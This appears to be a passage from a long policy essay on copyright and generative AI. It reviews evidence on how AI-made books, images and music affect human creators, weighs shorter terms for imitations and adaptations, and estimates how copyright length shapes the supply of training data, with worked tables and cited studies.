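AI has already increased the number of new books. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) count about ten million new English-language ebooks on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases were stable at around 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen titles. It found almost no AI text before 2023, but detected it in 30% of new titles in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% in 2025.

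Few people read most of these books. The AI titles averaged 5.9 reader ratings, compared with 81.9 for the human ones. After allowing for a book's age and category, AI titles had about 61% fewer ratings. Much of the gap comes from who uses AI, because authors whose earlier books had done poorly were more likely to adopt it. Among books by the same author, those written with AI also did worse, but the gap was only a little over a third as large. The gap also narrowed each year from 2023 to 2025.

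Growth in book releases brought no detectable improvement among the 200 most popular new titles in each category each month, but lower-ranked titles became more popular than titles of the same rank used to be. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the value readers got from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The abstract of a newer version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain modest without giving a figure.

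They also found that authors active before 2023 have since released more books, and concluded that AI did not displace them. But the study has no data on authors' income, which can fall even as they publish more.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction books from January 2023 to March 2026 through the same company's detector and combined the results with daily Amazon sales data from a large publisher. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of titles and 11.3% of revenue. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in mid-2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 in a year.

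Two of the results bear on what happens to human authors:

- The number of books selling in a quarter rose 19-fold, while revenue rose about 9-fold. This overstates the dilution, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. At the start every book was new, and by the end most were old, so revenue per book would have fallen even without AI.
- Books with no AI text earned less in their first 90 days if they came out in 2025 than if they came out in 2023, in seven of eight genres. This comparison is fairer because it looks at books of the same age. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per human book rose 35%.

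The second result is the best evidence that AI competition costs human novelists money. Weaker authors tend to switch to AI, which should raise average revenue per book among the rest, yet that average fell. But the result only compares genres and years, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading quickly, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025, so something else was affecting the market too.

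Both studies used the detector Pangram, which recognised 97% of the prompted passages in the experiment with famous authors as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A later version may do better. If it doesn't, these studies probably count the closest imitations, which matter most to an author, as human-written books.

### Images, illustration and music

Stronger evidence comes from a large marketplace for stock images. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept them out of some markets, mainly those for images containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the markets that AI images entered with those that excluded them. Prices on the site are fixed, so competition affects the number of sales.

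*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026) has the newest estimates. Once AI images were allowed, the number of new images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. The number of artists making images without AI fell by 29%, so sales per remaining artist barely changed. Those who stayed may still have lost sales, because the artists who left seem to have been the weaker ones, and their departure alone should have raised the average.

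Some of the fall came before the competition began. Anticipating it, artists in the affected markets cut their output of non-AI images by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the new policy taking effect, according to the 2025 version of the study. Smaller, niche markets shifted almost entirely to AI. Markets for pictures of people kept more of their human artists, possibly because an image of a person requires a signed release.

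Illustrators reacted similarly on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. On October 3, 2022, NovelAI, an American subscription service separate from Pixiv, released an image generator that was unusually good at this kind of art, and people began posting its pictures on Pixiv. By November, AI made 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, which need the same character to look the same in every panel. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used the comic artists as a comparison group in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They found that illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%, and those who linked to a commercial page cut them by 14.3%. Their pictures also got fewer bookmarks, which matters because illustrators on Pixiv turn attention into paid subscriptions and commissions.

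Creators sometimes stop working for reasons other than lost income, though. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active, at least for a while, on another site after that site banned AI art. A drop in output after a platform adopts AI may therefore be partly a protest.

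AI may also lower the quality of the work that professionals still do. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI helped professional illustrators make a decent picture quickly but left them less to gain from further effort. Many stopped early and accepted a worse result.

Evidence on pay is weaker. Goldberg and Lam cite earlier before-and-after studies that found the largest effects in the writing and coding jobs that are easiest to automate. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Christos Makridis, compares American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, using official data from 2017 to 2024. It finds little sign of falling earnings through 2023 and mixed results for employment. These figures cover broad occupations that include many salaried workers, and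 they stop before most of the growth in AI books, so they cannot rule out large losses among freelancers.

The volume of AI music is known, but its effect on revenue is not. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that people were uploading 75,000 AI tracks a day, 44% of all new music on the service. According to another report, the share among new independent songs in China is 57% (both cited in *Dream Machine* (2026), a book on the creative economy). Uploads are a poor measure of lost revenue because streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, and a track that nobody plays takes no money from other tracks.

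### General competition and imitation of one work

A new detective novel can lose sales because there are suddenly thousands of other detective novels, or because someone has published a close imitation of it. Lutes treats competition from AI works in general and AI works that replicate particular human ones as separate questions. The distinction matters for copyright because a broader right could prevent only the losses caused by close imitations. Of the versions of copyright discussed so far, only the theory of market dilution would address losses from general competition.

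Almost all the market evidence is about the first kind. Goldberg and Lam measured how similar the images on the site were and found that AI images mostly clustered in areas that human artists had not covered before. The human artists lost sales to pictures unlike theirs, so a right against close imitation would have recovered little of the 28%.

The study of Pixiv comes closest to the second kind, because many illustrators there draw characters from existing franchises such as *Pokémon*. Kim and colleagues measured the number of AI pictures for each franchise relative to the number of human pictures before the launch. Illustrators cut their uploads most, and lost the most bookmarks, in franchises where this ratio was highest. Those most exposed also began drawing characters from more franchises, apparently to spread the risk. So closer substitutes do more harm. But the illustrators who lost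 out were usually borrowing the characters themselves. The study does not show what happened to the income of *Pokémon*'s owners, who may even have benefited from more pictures of their characters.

To look for borrowed language in books, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 best-selling AI books and 38% in the 50 best-selling human ones. Among the AI bestsellers, the share rose with revenue. This suggests that AI books draw on particular earlier books and that doing so may increase their revenue. However, the share was nearly as high in human bestsellers, and the method cannot identify which book a phrase came from or whether that book lost sales.

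### When originals earn their money

A right that lasts a few years protects a work well if most of its income arrives in those years. The default assumption so far has been that income falls 5% a year, so that a seven-year right covers 53% of what the work will ever be worth. Self-published fiction seems to age much faster. In the sample that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, the number of books ever released grew 38-fold in three years, but quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. Some of that difference could arise because later books started out weaker. Even if they began at half the income of the earliest ones, a book's income would have to fall by about half in a year to produce the observed figures. (This is a new and rough estimate, which assumes that releases never fell much during the period.)

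Books from established publishers probably earn money for longer, although according to evidence in the Eldred case, most copyrights were worthless by the time they came up for renewal. Films usually earn most of their cinema income within weeks of opening. Television and streaming then bring in money for much longer, but mainly for films people still remember.

Recordings more than 18 months old made up about 73% of American music consumption in 2024, by the count behind the Billboard charts. That is less than slow decay alone would produce. If listening to each song fell by only 5% a year, and every year's songs were equally popular, recordings older than 18 months would account for 93%. The actual share fits a song that earns at a steady rate for 18 months, drops to about a fifth of that rate and then declines by 5% a year.

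The table compares the three patterns, at the usual 6% discount rate.

| How income falls | Share of value in first 3 years | Share in first 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 27% | 53% |
| Sharp drop after 18 months, then 5% a year (music) | 54% | 70% |
| By half each year (self-published fiction) | 90% | Over 99% |

A three-year right would cover almost everything a typical self-published romance earns. For music, a seven-year right would leave out 30% of the value, which is the main evidence against a short right. That 30% is an average, and a few songs keep earning for decades. This is why investors pay so much for catalogues like Bruce Springsteen's, and songwriters may care about the small chance of writing such a song.

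But the catalogue argument is a stronger objection to a short ordinary copyright than to a short right to stop imitations. Someone who plays a 1975 Springsteen record usually wants that recording, and a machine-made song in the same style is a poor substitute. An old song that people still love is fairly safe from imitators as long as ordinary copyright stops others from copying it. Its owner needs a long copyright but has much less need for one that also covers imitations. A new song by an unknown band has no loyal listeners yet, so imitations can do the most damage in its early years.

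### Losing sales at once or losing them faster

If imitations take a fixed share of sales from the first day, the best copyright term in Pollock's formula stays at about 15 years. If they instead arrive gradually and make sales fall faster, the best term is shorter, at eight or nine years in the earlier calculation.

The difference also affects how useful the early years of a broad right are. The table shows what the novelist's book is worth to her on publication, assuming that without imitations her income would start at $10,000 and fall by about 5% a year. In the second column, imitations take 70% of her sales as soon as the right ends. In the third, her income falls by about 20% a year after the right ends.

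| Length of the broad right | Imitations take 70% at once | Imitations speed up the fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29,550 | $46,800 |
| 3 years | $48,500 | $56,700 |
| 7 years | $65,900 | $71,300 |
| 14 years | $83,100 | $85,600 |

The first three years of protection are worth $19,000 to her if imitations cut her revenue at once, and about $10,000 if they only speed up its decline.

The data tend to support an immediate loss. Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower revenue in a book's first 90 days, too early for a faster decline to have had much effect. AI pictures flooded Pixiv within a month of NovelAI's launch. General competition would be expected to cause an immediate loss, since rival books are already on sale when a novelist publishes. Imitations of her own book can't exist until it does, and imitators may wait to see whether it sells. A clone made in a day still arrives early for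 a novel that will earn money for years, but it could miss a film's opening or the first day of a news story.

So the data give little support for shortening ordinary copyright on the ground that imitations make works lose their value faster. The 70% loss also seems too pessimistic as an average, since the largest fall measured in any of these markets is the 28% drop for stock images. With a 28% loss from the first day, the novelist whose costs have fallen to $10,000, and who needs $30,000 from a success, would recover that amount in six years of ordinary copyright instead of four. The biographer who needs $90,000 would never recover it, because the book would be worth only about $70,900 to her. Both writers could lose more than 28%, because a market average includes many works that nobody imitates, and most of the image evidence concerns tools from 2022 and 2023.

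None of these studies follows one original's revenue after imitations of it appear, but such a study is possible. Chakrabarty and colleagues used daily Amazon sales records for about 500,000 titles, and language models could search new releases for books that closely resemble an earlier one. Researchers could then compare each imitated book with a similar book that nobody imitated, before and after the first imitation went on sale. They would need to account for imitators choosing books that are already rising, and for imitations that no detector recognises. The study could also test whether readers who know that a machine wrote the imitation still buy it at a lower price, which the blind experiments cannot show.

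## What long rights do to sequels, remixes and adaptations

A machine-written mystery with a new sleuth probably breaks no law, even if it takes sales from the novelist. But a machine-written sequel about her retired judge is a derivative work, and she controls those for as long as her copyright lasts. The same goes for films, translations and games. AI makes all of these cheaper to produce, so a long copyright now stops people from making far more works than it used to.

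Samuelson (2013) notes in *The Quest for a Sound Conception of Copyright's Derivative Work Right* that for more than 200 years after the Statute of Anne, authors in England and the United States had no statutory right to control derivatives of their works. Under the American law of 1790, anyone could have turned a novel into a play without the novelist's permission.

### Why one owner controls the adaptations

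Film or sequel rights can be worth as much as the work itself, and they make up a larger share of its remaining value as it ages. *A Theory of Copyright's Derivative Right and Related Doctrines* (Abramowicz 2005) gives the example of a film whose copyright is worth $100 million, half from the film and half from its sequels. Once the film has sold $40 million in tickets, sequels account for $50 million of the $60 million still to come.

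Another reason to let authors control adaptations is that later adapters then have only one owner to deal with. *Intellectual Property: The Law and Economics Approach* (Posner 2005) gives the example of an English novel whose French translation is owned by someone other than the novelist. A Spanish translator would need permission from both owners, because two translations of the same book overlap so much that the owner of the French one might sue. If the novelist controls every translation, the Spanish translator needs only her permission. AI weakens this argument. In the United States nobody owns the copyright in a purely machine-made translation, so cheap machine translations would not create many new owners.

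The claim that sequels take sales from the original is less convincing. Abramowicz thinks they rarely do, because someone who enjoys one book in a series usually wants the others too. In economic terms the two are complements, meaning that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In *Copyright, Derivative Works, and the Economics of Complements*, Lunney criticises copyright law for treating complements much as it treats substitutes. A free sequel about the judge could help the novelist sell her first book, though it would cost her the fee for a licensed sequel.

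### Can a character wear out?

Landes and Posner (2003), in *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright*, defend long rights as a way to prevent the overuse of popular characters, a reason separate from rewarding authors. They compare a popular character without copyright to a pasture that nobody owns, where each farmer grazes too many cattle because the damage falls mostly on the others. If anyone could use Mickey Mouse, they suggest, the public would soon tire of him, and his image would blur as one author portrayed him as a Casanova and another as cat food.

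This argument requires a real loss of enjoyment, not just a fall in Disney's income. If ten firms start selling Mickey mugs and the price drops from $10 to $2, buyers gain most of what Disney loses. But if people enjoy a Mickey mug less because they have seen too many, nobody gains what they lose. Liebowitz and Margolis draw the same distinction and admit that the two effects are hard to tell apart in practice.

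Landes and Posner's second argument is that long rights encourage owners to keep old works valuable. Disney has reportedly spent tens of millions of dollars refreshing Mickey for new generations of children, and it would have less reason to do so if rivals could share the benefit. Without copyright, a publisher that revived five forgotten novelists and succeeded with only one would have to absorb the losses on the other four, while rivals could reprint the one that sold.

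Landes and Posner therefore suggest letting owners renew a copyright as often as they like, for a fee. They expect most owners not to renew. Fewer than 11% of the copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964 were renewed after their first 28 years, and only 174 of the 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930 were still in print in 2001. The public domain might even grow, though without the most popular works. They think the case for unlimited renewal may be stronger if it applies only to future copyrights.

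They qualify the overuse argument, noting that Shakespeare seems to have kept his appeal despite the T-shirts and that nobody had measured how common the problem is. Overuse also partly corrects itself, because studios stop making films about a character once audiences are sick of it, although a single owner may foresee the boredom sooner.

Their case also depends on copyright being narrow. They expect a long copyright to do little harm because readers have many good substitutes and later authors need few licences. If lawmakers broadened copyright to stop imitations, that reason for accepting a long term would largely disappear.

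Liebowitz and Margolis give a more concrete example of damage to a character. The 2000 film of *The Grinch* cost more than $125 million. They argue that if the Grinch had appeared in cigarette advertisements or pornography just before its release, the film might have done worse, and that a studio that foresaw this might never have made it. But they acknowledge that studios also make many expensive films from public-domain stories, and that economists don't know whether exclusive rights would lead studios to make more or better ones.

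### When bargaining fails

Who holds the rights to a work matters to audiences mainly because owners and adapters don't always reach a deal. Economists who study inventions that build on one another have found several reasons why deals fail, and the same reasons apply to sequels.

The timing of licence negotiations can determine whether an adaptation gets made, a problem Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer analysed in 1995. Suppose an adaptation costs $100,000 to make and will earn $150,000. If the adapter makes it before asking permission, the owner can ignore the money already spent and demand half of the $150,000. The adapter would lose $25,000, so an adapter who foresees this never starts. If the two bargain beforehand, they can split the $50,000 profit and both gain.

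Bargaining early doesn't help if the owner cannot tell how profitable the adaptation will be. James Bessen and Eric Maskin stressed this problem in their work on sequential innovation. Suppose half of all adapters would make a profit of $20,000 and the other half $100,000, and the owner cannot tell them apart. A fee of $20,000 brings in $20,000 from every adapter. A fee of just under $100,000 brings in nearly $50,000 per adapter on average, because half of them pay it. The owner earns more with the high fee, which blocks all the less profitable adaptations.

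Long rights also increase the number of owners whose permission an adapter needs. Landes and Posner trace *West Side Story* back through *Romeo and Juliet* and an earlier version of that story to Ovid. If copyright had existed in Ovid's time and his heirs had kept renewing it, the producers might have needed three licences.

### The race to make the same thing

Abramowicz thinks preventing some adaptations may be the derivative right's main benefit. Although sequels seldom compete with the original, they do compete with one another. Without the right, several studios might have raced to film each *Harry Potter* book, and the later versions would mostly have taken viewers from the earlier ones.

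He explains the waste with a vegetarian cookbook that would earn its author $100,000 if it had no rival. If another writer could take half the market with a near-identical book, the second writer would be willing to spend up to $50,000 producing it, although readers would be no better off. The same waste occurs at a gold mine worth $100,000 if anyone can claim an equal share by buying $1,000 of equipment. In that case, 100 people will come, and together they will spend as much as the gold is worth.

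Cheaper tools do not solve this problem. If the equipment cost $10, 10,000 people would come, and they would still spend $100,000 in total. The $100,000 figure is a new calculation. A real audience does gain something from a second version, and Abramowicz accepts that some rivals' works would have high social value. He says it is an empirical question whether readers would be better off with more *Harry Potter* and less of everything else.

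His theory can justify a longer right over adaptations than over copies. It can even justify extending old copyrights, which the usual argument about incentives cannot. It therefore supports the opposite of what most critics of long copyright want.

### When an adaptation costs $10

AI changes the size of these effects. Suppose a popular novel could inspire one adaptation worth at least $1 million to its audience, ten worth at least $100,000, a hundred worth at least $10,000, and so on down to 100,000 worth at least $10. Suppose also that reaching a deal with the owner takes $2,000 of people's time, however small the project. (The figures are invented.)

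| Cost of making an adaptation | Number worth making | Number worth making after the cost of a deal | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | About 10 | About $200 |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 333 | $432,000 |
| $10 | 100,000 | About 500 | $4.3 million |

When an adaptation costs as much as a small film, the owner's control blocks almost nothing, because a $2,000 negotiation rarely determines whether the adaptation gets made. But at a cost of $10, that control blocks more than 99% of the adaptations that someone would value. Most of these are worth little individually. Half of the 100,000 are worth less than $20, such as a birthday story in which the judge solves a crime in the reader's home town. The table assumes that owners never refuse or overcharge, so it understates the loss.

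But if anyone could publish an adaptation, people would publish more than the 100,000 good ones. Suppose they also published 900,000 that nobody wanted. If the makers of those were hoping for a hit, they would have wasted $9 million, about twice what the good ones added. If they made them for fun, the fun would presumably be worth the money, and the remaining harm would be clutter. If each of the million versions wasted ten seconds for 100 readers whose time was worth $15 an hour, the clutter would cost about $4.2 million, nearly as much as the good ones added.

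*Copyright and Attention Scarcity* argues for keeping the derivative right even as creation gets cheaper. Its reason is that newcomers would tend to make close substitutes for existing works if copyright were narrower, because that takes less time than making something distinctly original.

The argument applies only to versions that people publish. A reader who pays $10 for a private sequel doesn't waste anyone else's time or enter a race. She may reduce the novelist's income from an authorised sequel, but there is much less reason to protect the novelist from her than from a website selling thousands of sequels.

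### What happened when works became free to use

Some claims about overuse and neglect can be tested. In 2013 the law professors Christopher Buccafusco and Paul Heald compared bestselling novels from 1913 to 1922, which were in the public domain, with bestsellers from 1923 to 1932, which were still under copyright. The older books were significantly more likely to be available as audiobooks, although no publisher had an exclusive right to the text. In an experiment, listeners judged professional recordings of the two groups to be of similar quality. Bad recordings did seem to lower the value that listeners placed on a book, whether or not it was under copyright.

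The audiobook evidence is good evidence against neglect but weaker evidence against overuse, because an audiobook repeats the author's words and so cannot blur a character as a new story can. The cost of professional recording also limited how many people made audiobooks.

In a random sample of more than 2,000 books sold new on Amazon, Heald then found more titles from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Copyright seems to have kept many of the newer books off the market, since publishers can reprint the older ones without permission. Old hit songs were much easier to find online, so copyright doesn't always have this effect. Heald measured reprints rather than adaptations, but a book that nobody can buy is unlikely to inspire many sequels.

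The economist Abhishek Nagaraj came closer to measuring reuse. Google Books digitised old issues of the magazine *Baseball Digest*. Issues published before 1964 were in the public domain, while later ones were still under copyright. Both became equally easy to read online, so Nagaraj could compare how Wikipedia's editors used them. Copyright reduced reuse and cut traffic to the affected pages by about 20%. It reduced the reuse of pictures much more than text, because an editor can restate a fact about a player but cannot easily recreate a photograph. Pages about less famous players were affected most.

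The bargaining example predicts that pattern, because people will take the trouble to negotiate a license for a photograph of a star but not for one of a reserve catcher in an unpaid encyclopedia entry. The study does not show whether free use would flood a market, since Wikipedia has room for only a few pictures on each page and its editors remove the bad ones.

Cover songs are a middle case, because anyone may record one but has to pay a set royalty. Dalla Riva believes that American musicians would have released far fewer covers without this licence. Besides the Hendrix recording, he cites Jeff Buckley's version of Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" and Sinéad O'Connor's version of Prince's "Nothing Compares 2 U". These famous successes don't show how many covers the licence made possible or how many bad ones came with them, though nobody seems to think the bad ones ruined the originals.

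The test that Landes and Posner had in mind began in January 2024, when the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain. Low-budget horror films about him soon followed. Disney still owns the later versions of the character and its trademarks, so film-makers cannot pass off such films as Disney's. If overuse is a serious danger, demand for Disney's own Mickey should fall more over the next few years than demand for its fully protected characters.

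### Licensed AI versions of Disney's characters

An owner could avoid thousands of small negotiations by licensing a whole platform at once. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a deal of this kind. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could have made short videos with more than 200 Disney characters, and Disney+ would have shown a selection of the videos. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) reports that the plans collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI shut Sora down before they had finalised the agreement, and that no money changed hands.

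In August Disney made a similar deal with TikTok, which CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* (2026) also covered. Participating creators will get material from hundreds of Disney films and series, and Disney+ will again show a selection of their work. But as Lang explains, they will work with existing footage instead of generating new scenes from a prompt. The scheme starts with an American pilot. In November Disney returned to generative AI in a partnership with Adobe. Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, reports that the two companies will work on what they call "human-centered and artist-led" models tailored to Disney's properties.

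The OpenAI deal failed because OpenAI closed the product, so its failure is weak evidence about whether fans wanted the videos or whether Disney would have gained from them. The deal shows that a large owner will consider letting the public generate new scenes with its characters if it can choose what appears under its own name.

In the earlier example, a platform licence that added $10 to the cost of each adaptation would still allow 50,000 of them. The owner would receive $500,000, and the lost value would fall from $4.3 million to about $190,000. But few owners could arrange such a licence. Disney has characters that a platform wants, while a novelist who sells 2,000 books a year would probably wait a long time for an offer. A statutory licence like the one for cover songs could let people adapt her work for a fee, if it applied only to small projects and left her free to negotiate over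 a film.

### A shorter term for adaptations alone

The law could end the right over adaptations sooner than the right over copies. The main difficulty is that income from adaptations often arrives late. The table shows how much of that income's value, discounted at the usual 6% rate to the day the novel is published, the author would keep under terms of different lengths.

| Length of the right over adaptations | Income starts at once, falls 5% a year | Income starts after 10 years, then falls 5% a year | Income starts after 10 years, never falls |
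|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 years | 78% | 35% | 21% |
| 28 years | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| 56 years | Over 99% | 99% | 93% |

Seven years may be enough for a right against imitations, which tend to do their damage early, but it is too short for film rights. About 28 years would be more sensible, though it would still exclude some famous cases. The Grinch film that Liebowitz and Margolis describe came out 43 years after Dr. Seuss published the book in 1957. But when a book is published, a payment due in 43 years is worth only about 8 cents on the dollar, and very few authors will ever receive one.

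Abramowicz would object that a single owner should keep preventing wasteful races, especially late in the term. The objection is serious for published works, and the clutter calculation suggests that it gets stronger as costs fall. Still, a century is a long time to block a hundred thousand small adaptations in order to prevent a glut. Platforms can filter out bad sequels, and trademark law can stop anyone from presenting them as official, but neither can supply a good sequel that the owner's heirs refuse to allow.

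AI is also a reason to separate the term for adaptations from the term for exact copies, whatever their present length. AI greatly increases what readers lose when the law forbids adaptations, but it hardly changes what they lose when the law forbids exact copies, because the internet had already made copying almost free. A separate term of about 28 years for adaptations, with a statutory licence for small projects before then, would therefore serve readers better than one long term for everything, and new authors would lose little of the income that persuades them to write.

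The Berne Convention would make it hard for Congress to impose this on foreign authors, but American authors can already choose something like it. Tom W. Bell and the Mercatus Center published a book under terms meant to recreate the Copyright Act of 1790. The book's copyright will expire by 2042, and anyone may make a film of it now.

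## What a shorter term would do to the supply of training data

Companies copy millions of recent works to train AI models, so a shorter copyright term should give them more training data. How much more depends on which works they need. A shorter term would free existing works sooner, but it would slightly reduce the supply of new ones if some authors wrote less. If copyright were short but broad enough to cover training, developers would have to pay for the newest works or wait for the copyright to expire.

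### Where the term matters

Copyright's length makes little difference to a developer that may train on protected works without asking.

| Place | Rule for training, December 2026 | What a shorter term would change |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No statute on AI training; courts decide under fair use | Little if courts allow training on lawfully bought copies, a great deal if they don't |
| European Union | Anyone with lawful access may train, unless the owner has opted out in a form that machines can read | Frees works whose owners have opted out |
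| Japan | Anyone may train for analysis rather than enjoyment of the work, unless this unreasonably harms the owner | Almost nothing |

The European rule comes from a 2019 directive, which also lets research organisations ignore opt-outs when they train models for scientific research. Japanese government guidance excludes training that aims to reproduce the expression of particular works.

American courts have not settled whether developers may train AI on copyrighted books without permission. If Judge Alsup's view in *Bartz* prevails, a developer can buy a book, scan it and train on it. A shorter term would then save the developer only the price of a copy, which for most old books is a few dollars.

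A company that lawfully trains on books it bought still can't publish the scans, so each rival has to buy and scan its own. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, note that Google has spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, which only the largest companies could match. Copyright owners have also used takedown notices against public datasets that contain protected text. Even in countries that allow training on copyrighted text, a shorter term would let people share more of it, which would help universities, small developers and anyone who wants to inspect what a model learned from.

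Where developers do need permission, the term matters most for works whose owners can't be found. Carrier and Slater write that the vast majority of books under copyright are out of print, and that few of their owners actively manage them. Old publishing contracts often leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher holds the right to license training. A developer can't license such a book, but if the term is short, it can wait for the copyright to expire.

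### What anyone may use already

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Its 30 sources include government documents, patents, court rulings, scientific papers, open-source code, Wikipedia and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Only part of the text, mainly American books from before 1929, is included because its copyright expired. Most of the rest was free to reuse from the start, because its writers worked for the government or chose an open licence.

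To test the collection, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The first was trained on one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scored higher than older models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on factual knowledge and programming but worse on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. The second model was trained on two trillion tokens, and some sources had to be used as many as 16 times because free text of good quality was running out.

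*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on the same collection. It did better than other models of its size trained on open data, but worse than models trained on text whose use might infringe copyright. For *Common Corpus* (2025), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues assembled about two trillion tokens in many languages, and they report that their two small models match others of similar size. These results show that free text can support a respectable small model, but none of the models comes near the leading systems of 2026.

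A shorter term would enlarge the free stock of training data by adding more old library books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, containing 242 billion tokens. In the wider collection, 89% of the volumes with a usable date appeared between 1820 and 1920. Harvard's team first released the text for non-commercial use only, and readers had to accept its terms before downloading. Because whoever scans a book can set conditions on the scan, the end of copyright doesn't guarantee free access.

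The stock of text is much smaller in languages with fewer speakers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish text from before 1918. Harvard's collection is dozens of times larger.

### How many books a shorter term would free

In Pollock's count, 75% of books would be in the public domain under a 15-year term, compared with 19% under existing law. Both shares fit a model in which the number of new titles published each year grows by about 1.9%, if books enter the public domain roughly 87 years after publication under existing law. A rough estimate of the share of books older than *T* years is then *e*^(−0.0192*T*).

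The table applies this formula to Pollock's 3.46 million books and to the 40 million that Google has scanned. (These are new and rough estimates. They ignore the treaties, which rule out all three terms for most foreign books.)

| Term | Share of books in the public domain | Newly free, of 3.46 million | Newly free, of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 38% | 0.7 million | 8 million |
| 28 years | 58% | 1.4 million | 16 million |
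| 14 years | 76% | 2.0 million | 23 million |

A book of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, so 23 million books would supply about 3 trillion. That is three times what Kandpal and colleagues used to train their first model, but a twelfth of what went into Qwen3 8B. Google's scans include repeated editions, which would lower the total. The recent surge in self-published ebooks lowers the share of books that any term would release from copyright, though many of those ebooks contain AI text that developers would not want.

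### What old text leaves out

A model trained only on old text does worse than one trained on recent text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 with an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web with the same amount of computing. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, but the old-text model scored lower on knowledge questions. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

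Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poor transcription of scanned texts. In separate tests, a model trained on machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised that to 70%. Better transcription can make old texts more useful for training without any change in copyright. Levine and colleagues expect to collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think could support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

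Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went back further and trained a model on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. It answered 43% of questions in an easy science test correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77%. When they rewrote a test of common sense in the prose of the 1800s, the old-text model's score rose from 36% to 40% and the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%, so some of the apparent weakness of old text comes from a mismatch in style between the training text and the test.

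Both teams also measured how poorly their models predicted short descriptions of historical events. The error rose for events after the training text ended. For the 1930 model, it rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. A model several decades out of date therefore loses little more with each further decade, which suggests that the most recent years of text matter most.

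These experiments remove about a century of writing, whereas a 14-year term would hold back only 14 years. Peukert's estimate that training data loses half its usefulness in three to five years is more relevant here.

### What developers have paid

Licence prices are another indication of what recent work is worth. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites a report that OpenAI offered between $1 million and $5 million a year to license news articles. In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training licence.

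The settlement in *Bartz* paid about as much per book, but the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay was for having downloaded pirated books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books, which makes about $3,000 each before costs. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge said this gives authors and publishers "meaningful relief". Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April, and only 350 of them validly opted out. If the lawyers received the full 25% allowed and administration cost about $15 million, each claimed book would bring in about $2,500, which many authors must split with a publisher. According to the Authors Guild, any money not spent on fees stays in the fund, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files.

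The settlement's $3,000 per book is a poor guide to a book's training value. It compensates for piracy, at four times the usual legal minimum of $750 per infringed work, and is the same whatever the book's age or sales. The class also excludes books whose owners had not registered them in time. The settlement covers only Anthropic's past copying, so authors can still sue over the outputs of its models.

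A shorter term would have changed how much Anthropic owed, though. It downloaded the libraries in 2021 and 2022, and under a 14-year term every book published before 2007 would already have been free to copy.

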